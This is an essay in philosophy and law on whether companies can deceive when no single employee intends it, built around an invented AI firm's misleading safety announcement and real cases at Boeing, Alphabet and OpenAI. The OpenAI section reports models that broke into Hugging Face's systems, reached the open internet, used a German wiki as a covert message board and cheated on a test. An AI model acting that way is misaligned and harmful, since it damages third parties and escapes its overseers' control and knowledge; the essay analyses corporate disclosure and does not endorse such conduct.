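If Marsili is right, lying does not require an intention to deceive. But his argument doesn't settle whether someone can deceive people without trying to, because nobody believes the witness or the fictional Volkswagen, and so neither deceives anyone.

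### Keeping the spokesperson in the dark

Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, thinks the intention condition gives companies a loophole. In her example, a journalist asks a pharmaceutical company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is still safe if someone crushes the pill's coating. The spokesperson has no time to consult anyone, so she guesses that it is. The directors know from confidential tests that crushing the coating raises the risk of overdose and addiction, but they learn of her answer only afterwards.

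The company has asserted something that it believes to be false, so it meets Lackey's first two conditions. But if a group's intentions depend on what its members intend, it fails the third, because the directors did not know that the spokesperson was speaking. Hyska then adds a scheming executive who kept the spokesperson uninformed and the directors out of the way so that nobody could say the company had intended to deceive. Lackey wanted a theory that would stop companies from avoiding responsibility, but under hers this company seems to avoid it by keeping its spokesperson ignorant.

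Hyska argues that Lackey's explanation of group lying makes it hard for her to say that a company can have an intention that hardly any of its members are aware of. Lackey holds that a group's statements can be independent of its members because people can authorise others to speak for them. People cannot authorise others to intend things for them, so by the same reasoning a group's intentions should depend on its members.

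The scheming executive is a problem for Lackey, but his case still has an individual deceiver, since he used an innocent spokesperson to deceive the public. In a harder case, nobody schemes. Press officers who have read Larkfield's test results give careful answers, which turn into alarming headlines. Those who have not read them give confident answers and get better coverage. Managers notice who does well in interviews and promote them. After five years, nobody who speaks to journalists has read the results, and nobody arranged this. If we call this deception, we need an account of deception that does not begin with anyone's intention.

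### Could a network be the deceiver?

The deceiver may be a wider group than the company. Clinkenbeard (2023), in *Collective Deception*, argues that a diffuse network is responsible for a disinformation campaign, and not a single company as Lackey supposes. The tobacco companies needed scientists, doctors and reputable publishers to make doubts about the dangers of smoking look credible. She holds that they misrepresented scientific knowledge rather than their own beliefs, so we need not ask what any group believed. On her account, those who make a claim look credible are responsible, whether or not they assert it.

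Outsiders would also have made readers of Larkfield's announcement more confident of something false. A newspaper might summarise the announcement, a professor might call the results encouraging, and an outside testing firm might let Larkfield use its logo. Clinkenbeard's view draws attention to these contributions, which a theory of company lies would ignore.

But it is hard to see how the network could be the deceiver in the pure case. *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, a study of the "tobacco strategy", models an industry that promotes independent research favourable to it, funds more research and publishes only selected results. It finds that this can be extremely effective even when policymakers respond rationally to all the evidence they have, and that journalists who try to report fairly can inadvertently have the same effect on public belief. These journalists spread a false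 impression, but it would be unfair to call them deceivers, or even parts of one. The tobacco network had companies at its centre that wanted the public to doubt the science. Without anyone like that, a network may just be many people passing on the same mistake.

### Deception as a function

Functional accounts, such as Krstić's analysis of human deception, focus on what a form of behaviour is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so pumping is its function. Some female fireflies imitate the flashes of females of another species and eat the males that respond. The female need not have any idea what the males believe. The imitation persists because it fools them, and biologists commonly call it deception.

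In the same way, a company's practice deceives if it persists because it produces false beliefs. Larkfield's habit of promoting uninformed press officers seems to qualify. Many companies could acquire such a habit much faster. Suppose Larkfield shows 1,000 readers a version of the announcement with the warning about safeguards and another 1,000 a version without it. In the first group 52% say they would trust Tern, compared with 71% in the second, and software automatically publishes the winner. The software selected the shorter version for being misleading if it won because readers wrongly concluded that Tern was harmless, but not if it won because they found it clearer. Larkfield could find out by asking readers what they thought Tern would do without its safeguards.

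This account correctly excludes honest mistakes. Suppose a fault in the researchers' scoring program counts some half-helpful answers as refusals. The researchers check a sample by hand and find nothing wrong. An outsider discovers the fault a month later, and Larkfield publishes a correction. The original announcement caused a false belief, but that is not why the fault persisted, so there was no deception.

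A series of honest mistakes can mislead people systematically if researchers recheck only bad news. Suppose Larkfield makes 20 such mistakes over several years, of which 10 make its models look safer than they are and 10 make them look more dangerous. Its researchers recheck results that disappoint them, so they find nine of the alarming mistakes but only two of the flattering ones. Eight flattering mistakes and one alarming one remain in the published record. On the functional account, the habit of rechecking only bad news deceives people if the company keeps it because of the impression it creates, and not merely because nobody has thought to change it.

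The account's main weakness is that it is often unclear which effect keeps a practice going. A firefly that did not fool its prey would go hungry, but Larkfield would benefit from reassured customers whether or not the reassurance was justified. So its vetting may persist because it reassures customers, and that reassurance is only sometimes false. We could loosen the account to say that a practice deceives if it persists because it creates an impression, whether or not the impression is true. This comes closer to what is wrong at Larkfield, but it would also cover much ordinary advertising.

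The account is also of little use for judging a first occasion. Larkfield's editor cut the warning once, to save space. Unless that cut was part of an established practice, the false belief had no practice to sustain.

### Deception as carelessness

We could instead say that someone deceives people if she causes a false belief that reasonable care would have prevented. This idea does not depend on the detailed legal notion of negligence. Hormio's good-faith condition and Schwengerer's idea of evidence that a group ought to have both suggest a similar standard. Larkfield falls short of this standard. The company had the test logs and the final text in the same building, and a researcher who read both would have seen the problem in minutes.

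An honest mistake is not necessarily deception. The researchers who checked their scoring program by hand took reasonable care. Hormio describes a group that, after reasonable research, chooses what it believes is the best available treatment for its members, but misses a better one whose developer could barely afford to market it. The group acts in good faith as long as it reconsiders when someone tells it about the better treatment.

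Carelessness doesn't seem to be enough for deception, because careless mistakes are still mistakes. Suppose nobody at Larkfield updates the support hours on its website, and customers call when the office is closed. The company has carelessly given them a false belief, but hardly anyone would say that it had deceived them. We might also require that the carelessness favour the company, as it did when Larkfield's departments removed bad news and left good news alone. But if we then ask why a company's carelessness always favours it, we are again asking about the practice's function.

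This table shows how the three accounts treat the cases:

| Case | Intention | Function | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor who knows everything cuts the warning to fool readers | Deception | Deception, if her plan gives the cut its function | Deception |
| Researchers miss a scoring fault despite sensible checks | No deception | No deception | No deception |
| The Tern announcement, as first told | No deception | No deception, unless the cuts belong to a practice that persists by misleading | Deception |
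| Software publishes a version because readers misunderstand it | No deception | Deception | Deception, if someone should have asked why it won |
| Nobody updates the support hours | No deception | No deception | Deception |

The last row seems to me a good reason not to define deception as carelessness. We can say that Larkfield carelessly misled its readers, which is a serious charge but does not suggest a purpose that nobody had. Readers may still insist that they were deceived, and in one sense they are right, just as a traveller can say that a mirage deceived him. "Deceived" can describe a person's state without implying that anyone is guilty of causing it.

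The functional account better fits what we mean by "deception". A practice that survives by misleading people resembles a plan in an important respect, because the false belief helps explain why the company continues the practice. It is therefore reasonable to say that a company with such a practice is deceiving people, even if the Tern announcement alone gives us no reason to say so.

### Indifference to the truth

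Some statements fall between a lie and an honest mistake because the speaker does not care whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit. Marsili adapts an example of Lackey's about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, after which environmental groups criticised the chemicals BP was using to disperse the oil. In Marsili's version, BP's executives agree to say that the chemicals are safe, though they have no idea whether this is true and never try to find out. Marsili classifies the statement as bullshit because BP was no more confident that it was false than that it was true. In *When Do Groups Know* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Lackey writes that if BP really lied about the chemicals, it must have believed that they were unsafe. The same statement could therefore be a lie or bullshit, depending on what BP's executives thought.

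The traditional definition of deception does not cover this BP, because it does not believe its claim is false. Carson's looser definition does if the claim is false, because the executives do not believe it is true either. More simply, a company that says a chemical is safe implies that it has investigated, and the executives know they have not. If they are counting on the public to assume they have, they are deceiving the public about that, even if the chemicals turn out to be harmless.

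Nobody at Larkfield was so cynical. The researchers cared whether the numbers were right, and the lawyers and the editor thought that what remained was fair. But no department was responsible for checking whether readers would get a true picture. If Tern had also refused all 400 requests with its safeguards off, the lawyers would have had no dangerous answers to cut, and readers would have concluded that nobody could get help with weapons from Tern. In fact the lawyers cut the 240 dangerous answers, and readers concluded the same thing. Larkfield's vetting checks whether each sentence is true but not whether the overall impression is. The effect on readers is much like that of bullshit, though the word seems harsh for a company whose staff all cared about the truth of the part they checked.

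### When the company believes its own reassurance

A misleading announcement can also mislead the company that wrote it. Zsámboki's master's thesis, *Organisational Self-Deception* (2024), describes a communications department that puts only good results in its press releases. If the company then bases its annual report on those releases, it may end up with an overly positive view of itself without anyone intending it. At Larkfield, the risk committee might read last year's announcements instead of the test logs, conclude that Tern is harmless and recommend a smaller safeguards team.

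Zsámboki uses the philosopher Eric Funkhouser's minimal definition of self-deception, which requires only a motive and irrational handling of evidence. Stronger definitions are puzzling because if I deceive myself as I would deceive another person, I seem to have to know the truth and not know it at the same time. Hyska suggests that this would be less puzzling for groups on Lackey's theory. On that theory, a group's beliefs depend on its operative members while its spokespeople make its assertions, so different parts of the group could be the deceiver and the deceived.

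Even if Larkfield believes its own reassurance, Hormio would probably say that it is lying when it repeats the reassurance to the public, like the fossil fuel company she discusses. She argues that when directors let their biases override their scientists' evidence, the resulting position is closer to a desire than a belief. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas a desire is about how we would like the world to be.

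This argument proves too much, because it would also make a liar of a father who is convinced of his son's innocence against all the evidence and tells the neighbours so. He is wrong, and perhaps he has deceived himself, but he is not lying to them. Hormio's better argument is that the company's own scientists still know the truth, which has no parallel in the father's case.

A company may also not fully believe its own reassurances. Zsámboki borrows Eric Schwitzgebel's view that a belief is a cluster of tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways, so someone can be in between believing and not believing. Larkfield might tell investors that Tern is harmless while it pays engineers to maintain the safeguards and keeps the tester's rewording trick secret because attackers could use it. It would have little reason to take these precautions if it fully believed its own announcement.

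A sincere company can still have a practice that works by misleading people. Zsámboki, following Funkhouser, lists among the benefits of self-deception that it helps people sell themselves. Suppose Larkfield promotes the executives who believe most firmly in Tern because customers find them convincing. The executives don't deceive anyone on purpose, but the company keeps choosing them because their mistaken confidence spreads to its customers.

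## What do documented cases show about who knew and who intended?

Larkfield is invented, so its story can include exactly what each employee knew. For a real company, that information has to come from regulators, courts and journalists, who usually learn about only some of the people behind a statement. As with Larkfield, the question is whether any one person knew the missing facts, saw the final text and expected readers to draw the false conclusion.

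### Boeing's press release about the 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia. On 27 November, after the Indonesian government released a preliminary report on the crash, Boeing issued a press release. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), Boeing picked out facts from the report which suggested that pilot error and poor maintenance had contributed. Boeing also assured the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies".

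Boeing left out its own findings. According to a summary of the SEC's order by the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2022), investigators had identified a flight control function called MCAS as a cause of the crash. A faulty sensor had repeatedly activated it when it should have been inactive. That month, an internal Boeing safety review had concluded that MCAS posed an ongoing "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had already begun to redesign it.

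The release's account of the Indonesian report was a selective statement in the strict sense, since the SEC accused Boeing of highlighting some of the report's facts and playing down others, not of inventing any. The assurance about safety is worse because it is a direct claim about the plane and is hard to reconcile with the internal review.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, edited and approved the release. The SEC found that he knew MCAS was an ongoing safety issue, so the same person knew the missing facts and approved the final text. The SEC did not have to determine what he expected readers to conclude, because the charges were based on negligence, which requires no intention to mislead. In a later document, the SEC restated their basis as Boeing and Muilenburg's failure to take reasonable care to give investors all the facts they needed.

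One can know a fact and still carelessly fail to see that leaving it out will mislead people. Muilenburg may have thought that airlines could fly the plane safely while Boeing redesigned MCAS, in which case his assurance was sincere. He may instead have wanted to calm people with an account he knew was partial, which would make him an ordinary deceiver. The settlement is compatible with both explanations. Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, but neither admitted or denied the findings, and no court tested them. Even if he was sincere, his case differs from Larkfield's because dividing the work among departments did not keep him from the facts.

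Muilenburg's next statement involved even less vetting. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, bringing the death toll from the two accidents to 346. About six weeks later he told analysts and reporters that no "surprise or gap" had slipped through the plane's safety certification process, and that Boeing had gone back and confirmed this. According to the SEC, he was aware of information that called parts of the process into question. Other people's edits could not explain what he left out, because he was speaking for both himself and Boeing.

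### Boeing's admission and the pilot's acquittal

In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted to a conspiracy to defraud the United States, in which two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, about MCAS before the crashes. The case concerned what Boeing had told the regulator, not the press release. Prosecutors tried only one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Boeing's admission attributed the deception to individuals, although the case may at first seem to show a company with a guilty intention that no individual had.

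Boeing's admission, however, concerned two employees and did not attribute to the company any intention beyond theirs. Forkner's acquittal meant that prosecutors had not proved his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not that the jury found him honest. A company may accept a version of events to end a prosecution, while a pilot who faces prison has every reason to contest it. So the settlement and the trial ended with different conclusions about what the same people had done, and neither is evidence that Boeing had an intention separate from its employees'.

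The case ended without a trial of the company. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the settlement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea agreement. The department then made a new agreement not to prosecute, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the department's request.

### Alphabet and the Google+ privacy flaw

In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had let outside developers collect private details such as email addresses and birth dates for three years. Google had kept only the latest two weeks of access records, so it could only estimate that the flaw had exposed hundreds of thousands of users. Facebook was then in a scandal because Cambridge Analytica, a research firm, had harvested its users' data. Google did not announce the flaw until October, on the day the Wall Street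 Journal reported it.

Rhode Island, acting for its employees' pension fund, sued Google's parent company, Alphabet, for securities fraud. Judge Ikuta (2021), in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, wrote the ruling of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on whether the suit could go ahead. At that stage a court takes well-supported allegations as true, so the events described below are the plaintiffs' allegations, not findings by the court.

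Around April 2018, Google's legal and policy staff wrote a memo about the flaw and other weaknesses the investigation had found. They warned that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest", could put Google in the spotlight alongside Facebook or even instead of it, and almost guaranteed that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before Congress. Pichai and other senior executives read the memo. He and Lawrence Page, the chief executive of Alphabet, then chose not to disclose.

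On 23 April Alphabet stated in a quarterly report that there had been "no material changes" to the risks described in its last annual report, where it had warned that a security failure could damage its reputation and drive users away. It repeated the statement in July. The court held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something could go wrong when it already has. Alphabet argued that Google had already fixed the flaw. The court responded that fixing a flaw does not undo the consequences for a company whose business depends on trust, and that the memo had also covered other weaknesses.

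Whoever typed "no material changes" may have known nothing about Google+. An accountant could have copied the phrase from an earlier report in good faith, and the April and July versions were the same in substance. She would then be in the same position as Larkfield's editor. But according to the complaint, Page signed the reports, so what he knew mattered a great deal.

The plaintiffs did not directly allege that Page had read the memo, but the court inferred that he knew its contents because Pichai reported directly to him, he received weekly reports on Google's results, and the two had together approved a plan to close the consumer version of Google+. The court found it implausible that Pichai had hidden an enormous security problem from the head of the parent company while regulators were paying close attention to social networks. It also rejected the suggestion that Alphabet had known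 about the flaw and was merely negligent in not mentioning it.

Even if the court was wrong about Page, this would not be a pure case of deception without an individual deceiver, because Pichai would have known about the flaw and either planned the silence or let it continue. If the allegations are right, the case belongs with Nicotella's battery, where several people planned the omission together. Larkfield's legal staff made their cut with attackers in mind, whereas Google's had written down how the public and the authorities would react to the truth.

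That makes the memo unusually good evidence about whether an omission is a means or a side effect. A company can have a respectable reason to delay news of a security flaw, because attackers might use it. Google had closed the main flaw before Alphabet filed its reports, so this reason largely no longer applied, though the other weaknesses may have justified some caution. The reasons attributed to the staff concerned regulators, Facebook and Congress. When a company keeps quiet to avoid people's reaction, it intends for them not to know.

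### OpenAI's announcement of an "unprecedented cyber incident"

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had done it while the company was testing their hacking abilities (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described its findings as preliminary. The announcement lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so in Goffman's terms the public knows the principal of the statement but not who chose the words.

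In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), an Associated Press story, the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that describing the AI as acting on its own took some of the pressure off the company, because people had decided to switch off the safeguards. OpenAI had disclosed that decision in the same announcement, writing that the models were running with reduced refusals and without the filters it uses in its products. Cools's complaint is therefore about which fact readers would remember, and a company can put the emphasis in the wrong place, by mistake or on purpose, without leaving anything out.

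The statement's technical language was another problem. The National (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research group Palisade Research, rewrote OpenAI's lengthy statement "without cybersecurity jargon". Lay readers may get no more from a fact they cannot understand than from one an editor has cut. Still, if anyone meant the announcement to reassure people, it failed. It made headlines around the world, and a member of Congress, Greg Casar, called the news "extremely alarming".

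The announcement omitted an earlier incident that readers would have wanted to know about. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) summarises a longer report that OpenAI published on 26 August. By 26 May, eight weeks before the announcement, models that OpenAI was testing had found a way onto the open internet, and an internal team had noticed. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. "Unprecedented" may still be accurate, since OpenAI applied it to the break-in and not to the models' getting online, but readers could easily have taken it to mean that the company had no warning.

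Whether that omission was innocent depends on whether the people who wrote the July announcement had heard from the team that noticed the problem in May. If they had not, OpenAI in July looks a lot like Larkfield, where one group knew the awkward fact and another wrote the text. This is the closest the three companies' records come to a pure case of deception without an individual deceiver, but nothing OpenAI has published shows whether the writers had heard. In OpenAI's favour, it promised a fuller report in July and disclosed the May events in that report five weeks later, whereas Larkfield did nothing similar.

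In the September update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI wrote that it had "initially understood the Hugging Face incident primarily as a security issue". It had since come to see the break-in as a result of misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their task in ways people did not intend.

The July announcement partly supports this. OpenAI filed it under "Security", and most of the actions it lists concern vulnerabilities and access. Yet OpenAI also wrote there that the models had gone to extreme lengths to cheat on a test, and that it needed to strengthen their alignment. It therefore had the main facts for the second interpretation from the start. Langevoort's perceptual filters could explain why it gave them so little weight, since people who deal with break-ins all day tend to interpret incidents as break-ins. OpenAI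 may instead have chosen "security incident" because it sounded better, although the description was still unflattering, since the company was admitting that it had hacked another company.

### Who at OpenAI knew about the German wiki?

Another case gives more reason to suspect deliberate silence. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story of 4 September, reported that OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki for programmers as a message board since May. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it secret while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted investigators who wanted to look more widely at the agents' activity.

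An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. The spokesperson said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report about it, and that OpenAI had acted in good faith by working with outside experts and disclosing relevant incidents. The company also said it could not respond properly to the findings because Reuters and the researchers who found the activity had declined to share their report before publication.

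The next day OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on X. The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that the company also wrote that it needed to expand its disclosure practices and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. OpenAI did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known, or why it had waited until after the story to discuss the incident.

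Reports of who knew can change in the retelling. Nolan (2026), in the Fortune article *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, describes the Reuters sources as employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. According to the Reuters story as NDTV carried it, "officials" knew and legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider inquiry, which is a lesser charge against different people. The researchers also found that OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the wiki after the agents' activity there. This is evidence that someone at the company had noticed, but not that those employees helped write its public statements.

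If "weeks" means at least two, some officials knew by 21 August, five days before OpenAI published its report on the break-in. OpenAI's reply that the wiki had no place in that report is fair, but it doesn't address an update the company had added to its announcement on 28 July, which went beyond Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI said that it had found nothing else as severe or as large in scale, and that it was finding a small number of cases in which models had used exposed passwords or keys on other services. Both claims could be true even if OpenAI knew about the wiki, because posting messages on a website is less serious than breaking into one. But readers might have taken the update as a full account of what else the models had been doing. Whether it was a half-truth or an honest summary depends on whether anyone who worked on it knew about the wiki on 28 July, and "weeks" is too vague to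 settle that.

Nolan reports that on 7 September the European Commission confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. European rules require companies like OpenAI to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. If OpenAI met these deadlines, the date of the report would show roughly when the officials responsible for it learned of the incident.

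Representative Pat Ryan says that he and Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to ask if it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. Refusing to answer is different from making a selective statement. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point when it held that Google's leaders had not misled investors by leaving an empty chair at a Senate hearing. But a refusal cannot come about as Larkfield's announcement did, with each department cutting a little, because somebody has to read the question and decide not to answer. That person may have had a respectable reason, for example that the company was still investigating.

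If the Reuters sources are right, the wiki case is like that of the researcher at Larkfield who read the announcement on the morning of publication and kept quiet. If officials also agreed among themselves to say nothing, it belongs with the planned cases, though planning to stay silent for a while does not necessarily mean intending to give people a false belief.

### Why pure cases rarely come to light

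At Boeing and Alphabet, someone senior allegedly knew the important facts. These cases don't show that misleading statements usually arise this way, because outsiders tend to learn about such statements through a person who knew. Whistleblowers can only reveal what they know, and a plaintiff in a fraud case has to point to someone with a guilty state of mind. Alphabet's case came to court because staff wrote a memo and someone told the Wall Street Journal. At Larkfield, no one would know enough to write such a memo or go to a newspaper.

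Suppose companies issue 100 misleading statements, and half are pure cases, in which no individual knew the statement was misleading. Suppose also that outsiders discover 20% of the statements that somebody knew were misleading, but only 2% of the pure cases. They would then find ten with a knowing individual and one without. If we picked three of the discovered cases at random, there would be about a 75% chance that all three involved a knowing individual. If only ten of the 100 were pure, the chance would be about 97%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a short run of cases with a culprit is weak evidence about whether pure cases are common or rare.

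Pure cases may also be uncommon in large companies, because each added reviewer can cut something but might also recognise that the final text misleads. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of knowing the missing facts, reading the final text and realising how readers will take it, the chance that at least one of three does so is about 14%. With ten reviewers it is about 40%. This assumes that the chances are independent, which they often aren't in vetting. If the lawyers always go first and nobody after them sees an earlier draft, ten later reviewers may be no more likely than one to know what was cut.

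Langevoort expects bad news to weaken as it passes up through a company, but at Boeing and Google it reached the top. This may also reflect how outsiders find cases, since regulators and investors prefer to pursue senior people. OpenAI's handling of early signals in May fits his theory better. A team noticed the signals, but the company took weeks to respond in the way it later thought it should have.

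### What evidence would show a pure case?

Proving that a statement had no deceiver is harder than identifying one, because investigators must rule out everyone who knew the missing facts or worked on the text, and a gap in the records could hide a deceiver.

The best evidence would be a complete set of drafts, of the kind Reuters saw at Google, with a record of who opened each one and when. If an early draft of Boeing's press release had mentioned the internal safety review, investigators would need to find out who removed the mention and what reason they gave at the time. If no draft had mentioned it, they would need to find out whether the people who wrote the first one had heard of the review. Access records matter for test logs too, because a researcher who opened the file with the 240 answers on the morning of publication is more likely to have had them in mind than one who last saw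 it a month before.

Messages from the days around publication can show whether anyone thought about how readers would understand the statement. A message in which an employee predicts what the public will conclude, or how it would react to the omitted facts, is strong evidence against a pure case of deception without an individual deceiver. The absence of such messages is only weak evidence for one, since people who are hiding something often avoid writing it down.

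Outsiders can more easily observe how a company responds when it discovers the error. A company that misled people by accident has no reason to preserve the false belief except to avoid embarrassment. A correction published within days, without pressure from a reporter, is good evidence that nobody wanted the error. Google had a memo in April but did not speak publicly until October. A slow correction is weaker evidence that someone wanted the error, because lawyers will want to check the facts first and a company may begin to protect a mistake it made innocently.

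Larkfield could offer all this evidence except its lawyers' reasons for removing the 240 answers, which was the most important cut. Companies can often keep communications with their lawyers confidential, even in court. Larkfield would have to publish those reasons to show that no one had deceived the public, and the lawyers would probably advise against it.

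## How does the law judge a misleading statement that no single person intended?

If the 240 dangerous answers became public, Larkfield's investors and a state attorney general could both sue over the same two sentences. The investors would have to prove fraud, which requires a guilty state of mind. The attorney general would usually have to show only that the announcement was likely to mislead people, so Larkfield could win against the investors and still lose to the state.

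### Whose state of mind counts?

American investors usually sue over misleading statements under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covers half-truths as well as false statements. They must prove scienter, the intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, but every federal appeals court that has considered the question also accepts recklessness. The requirement protects companies that make honest mistakes, because a company that risked a fraud suit over every error would tell investors less.

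A 1995 law made these suits harder to bring. Investors must now set out facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, normally before they can demand any of the company's documents. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

The Supreme Court has never decided whose scienter counts when the defendant is a company. Erickson's 2024 Columbia Law Review note, *Structural Scienter*, describes how the regional appeals courts (circuits) have given different answers. They start from respondeat superior, an old rule that makes a company responsible for what its employees do in its service and for their state of mind when they do it. In the strictest form of the rule, the employee who made the statement must also be the one who intended to deceive. No circuit applies this form, which would let a company avoid liability by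 speaking only through people it had told nothing.

Suppose that Larkfield's shares are publicly traded, and that their price falls when a newspaper reports the 240 answers.

In Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi, the Fifth Circuit's *Southland* decision (2004) would apply. Courts there would consider the state of mind of the officials who made or issued the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or language for it. This covers nearly everyone involved at Larkfield, but at least one of them must personally have had scienter. The lawyers thought the warning was still in the text, and the editor had never heard of the 240 answers. Larkfield would win unless the investors could show that one of them was reckless.

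The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, adopted *Southland*'s list in its *Tellabs* decision (2008), but added that investors need not name the person. The court imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold one million SUVs in 2006 when it had sold none. Officials who knew enough to see that the claim was false would have had to approve such a dramatic announcement. There would therefore be a strong inference of scienter even if no outsider could identify those officials.

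Larkfield's investors could make the same argument, that whoever approved the announcement must have known about the 240 answers. The researchers and lawyers did know about the answers, but they did not know the final text. The General Motors example cannot be used to show that they did, because its inference that the officials knew the facts depends on the assumption that they saw the announcement.

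In New York, Connecticut or Vermont, the investors would face the Second Circuit's *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc* (2008). Dynex had sold bonds backed by loans to buyers of manufactured homes, and later disclosed that it had understated the repossession rate behind one set of bonds by about 34%. A pension fund that owned some of these bonds alleged that Dynex had hidden the real cause of their decline, careless lending. The trial judge found too little evidence of scienter against the two executives the fund had sued, but let the case continue against the company.

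Dynex argued that a company could not have scienter if the fund had failed to show it for any named person. The Second Circuit rejected that argument and quoted the General Motors example. It still ordered the trial court to dismiss the complaint, with permission to refile, because the fund had referred only to raw data on loan collections and had not identified any report that contradicted Dynex's statements. The managers might have been merely careless in relying on false information from subordinates. Larkfield's investors would have a stronger case on this point if the newspaper had printed the researchers' first draft.

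In the Second Circuit, failing to check information that one had a duty to monitor can also be a sign of recklessness. Larkfield's internal rules could therefore be decisive, because it would be much easier to call its lawyers reckless if their duties included reading the final text than if their job ended when they passed the draft on.

In Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky or Tennessee, the Sixth Circuit's *Omnicare* decision (2014) would apply. The court worried that an earlier precedent could make a company liable because a junior employee, perhaps in another country, knew that a statement was wrong. It therefore counted the states of mind of three groups: the person who made the statement, anyone who helped to prepare, review or approve it, and any senior manager or director who recklessly disregarded or tolerated it after publication. Suggesting what to leave out counts as helping to prepare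 a statement, so Larkfield's lawyers clearly belong in the second group.

*Omnicare* also applies to silence after publication. If a junior employee ignored a journalist's message asking about the model without safeguards, her silence would probably not make Larkfield liable. If she forwarded the message to the head of legal, who compared it with the announcement and left the announcement up, the head of legal's silence could. It is unclear how senior the employee must be, since the court said only that a vice president who conducted audits was potentially senior enough.

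| Decision | Whose state of mind counts | Nobody at Larkfield saw the whole | A researcher noticed before publication and stayed silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Southland* | Officials who make, order, approve or supply material for the statement | No fraud, unless somebody was reckless | Fraud is possible if she counts as an official |
| *Tellabs* | The same people, but investors need not name them at the start | The same, though the suit might survive the first stage | The same |
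| *Dynex* | Someone whose intent the law attributes to the company | The same as *Tellabs* | Fraud is possible if the law attributes her intent to Larkfield |
| *Omnicare* | Anyone who helped to prepare or approve the statement, and senior managers who tolerated it afterwards | No fraud, unless somebody was reckless | Fraud is possible because she helped to prepare it |

### An unnamed culprit and no culprit

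The Second Circuit said Dynex had confused the rules for starting a case with the rules for winning one. Investors can sometimes start a case without naming a culprit, but to win they must prove that an agent of the company committed a culpable act with scienter. If nobody at Larkfield had scienter, the company should win at trial, even if a judge had earlier found it plausible that somebody did.

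Few of these cases reach trial. Crow (2010) reports in *Riding the Fence on Collective Scienter* that, after the 1995 law, courts dismissed almost 44% of investors' fraud suits, companies settled nearly 56%, and fewer than 1% went to trial. The average settlement was nearly $29 million. Suppose a trial would cost Larkfield $10 million in fees, and it had a 90% chance of winning but would owe $200 million if it lost. The expected cost of the trial, in millions, is 10 + 0.1 × 200 = $30 million. Larkfield would therefore do better to settle for $25 million, even if its staff were honest.

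Some investors argue for collective scienter, under which a company can have scienter although no single employee does. A court might combine one employee's statement with another's knowledge, or add together what several employees knew. At the start of a case, such a claim is hard to distinguish from an accusation against an unnamed person because, as Erickson points out, investors can always imagine an anonymous fraudster whom the employees told what they knew.

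Crow uses a drug company to show how far the idea might reach. In the first version, the chief executive announces good trial results, unaware that scientists in a small foreign laboratory have found a terrible side effect and decided to tell nobody. In the second, the finance chief knows about the side effect and asks the staff to conceal it. In the third, the chief executive knows and lets the public relations department issue false statements. Crow would let investors sue in the second and third versions but not the first, because she thinks liability should require that an officer or director knew. Larkfield's case is more innocent than any of these, since each involves someone who chose to keep quiet.

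Courts have been wary of collective scienter. In 2020 the Second Circuit said it might infer it only in "exceedingly rare instances". The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has said the theory might suit some cases but has never based a decision on it, and in 2022 questioned whether it was viable. In the Google+ case, the same court relied on its inference that Alphabet's chief executive knew about the flaw.

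### Adding up what employees know

American courts have been more willing to combine employees' knowledge in criminal cases. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had not reported these withdrawals, although the law required banks to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. The trial judge told the jury that if several employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and that a company knows the sum of those parts.

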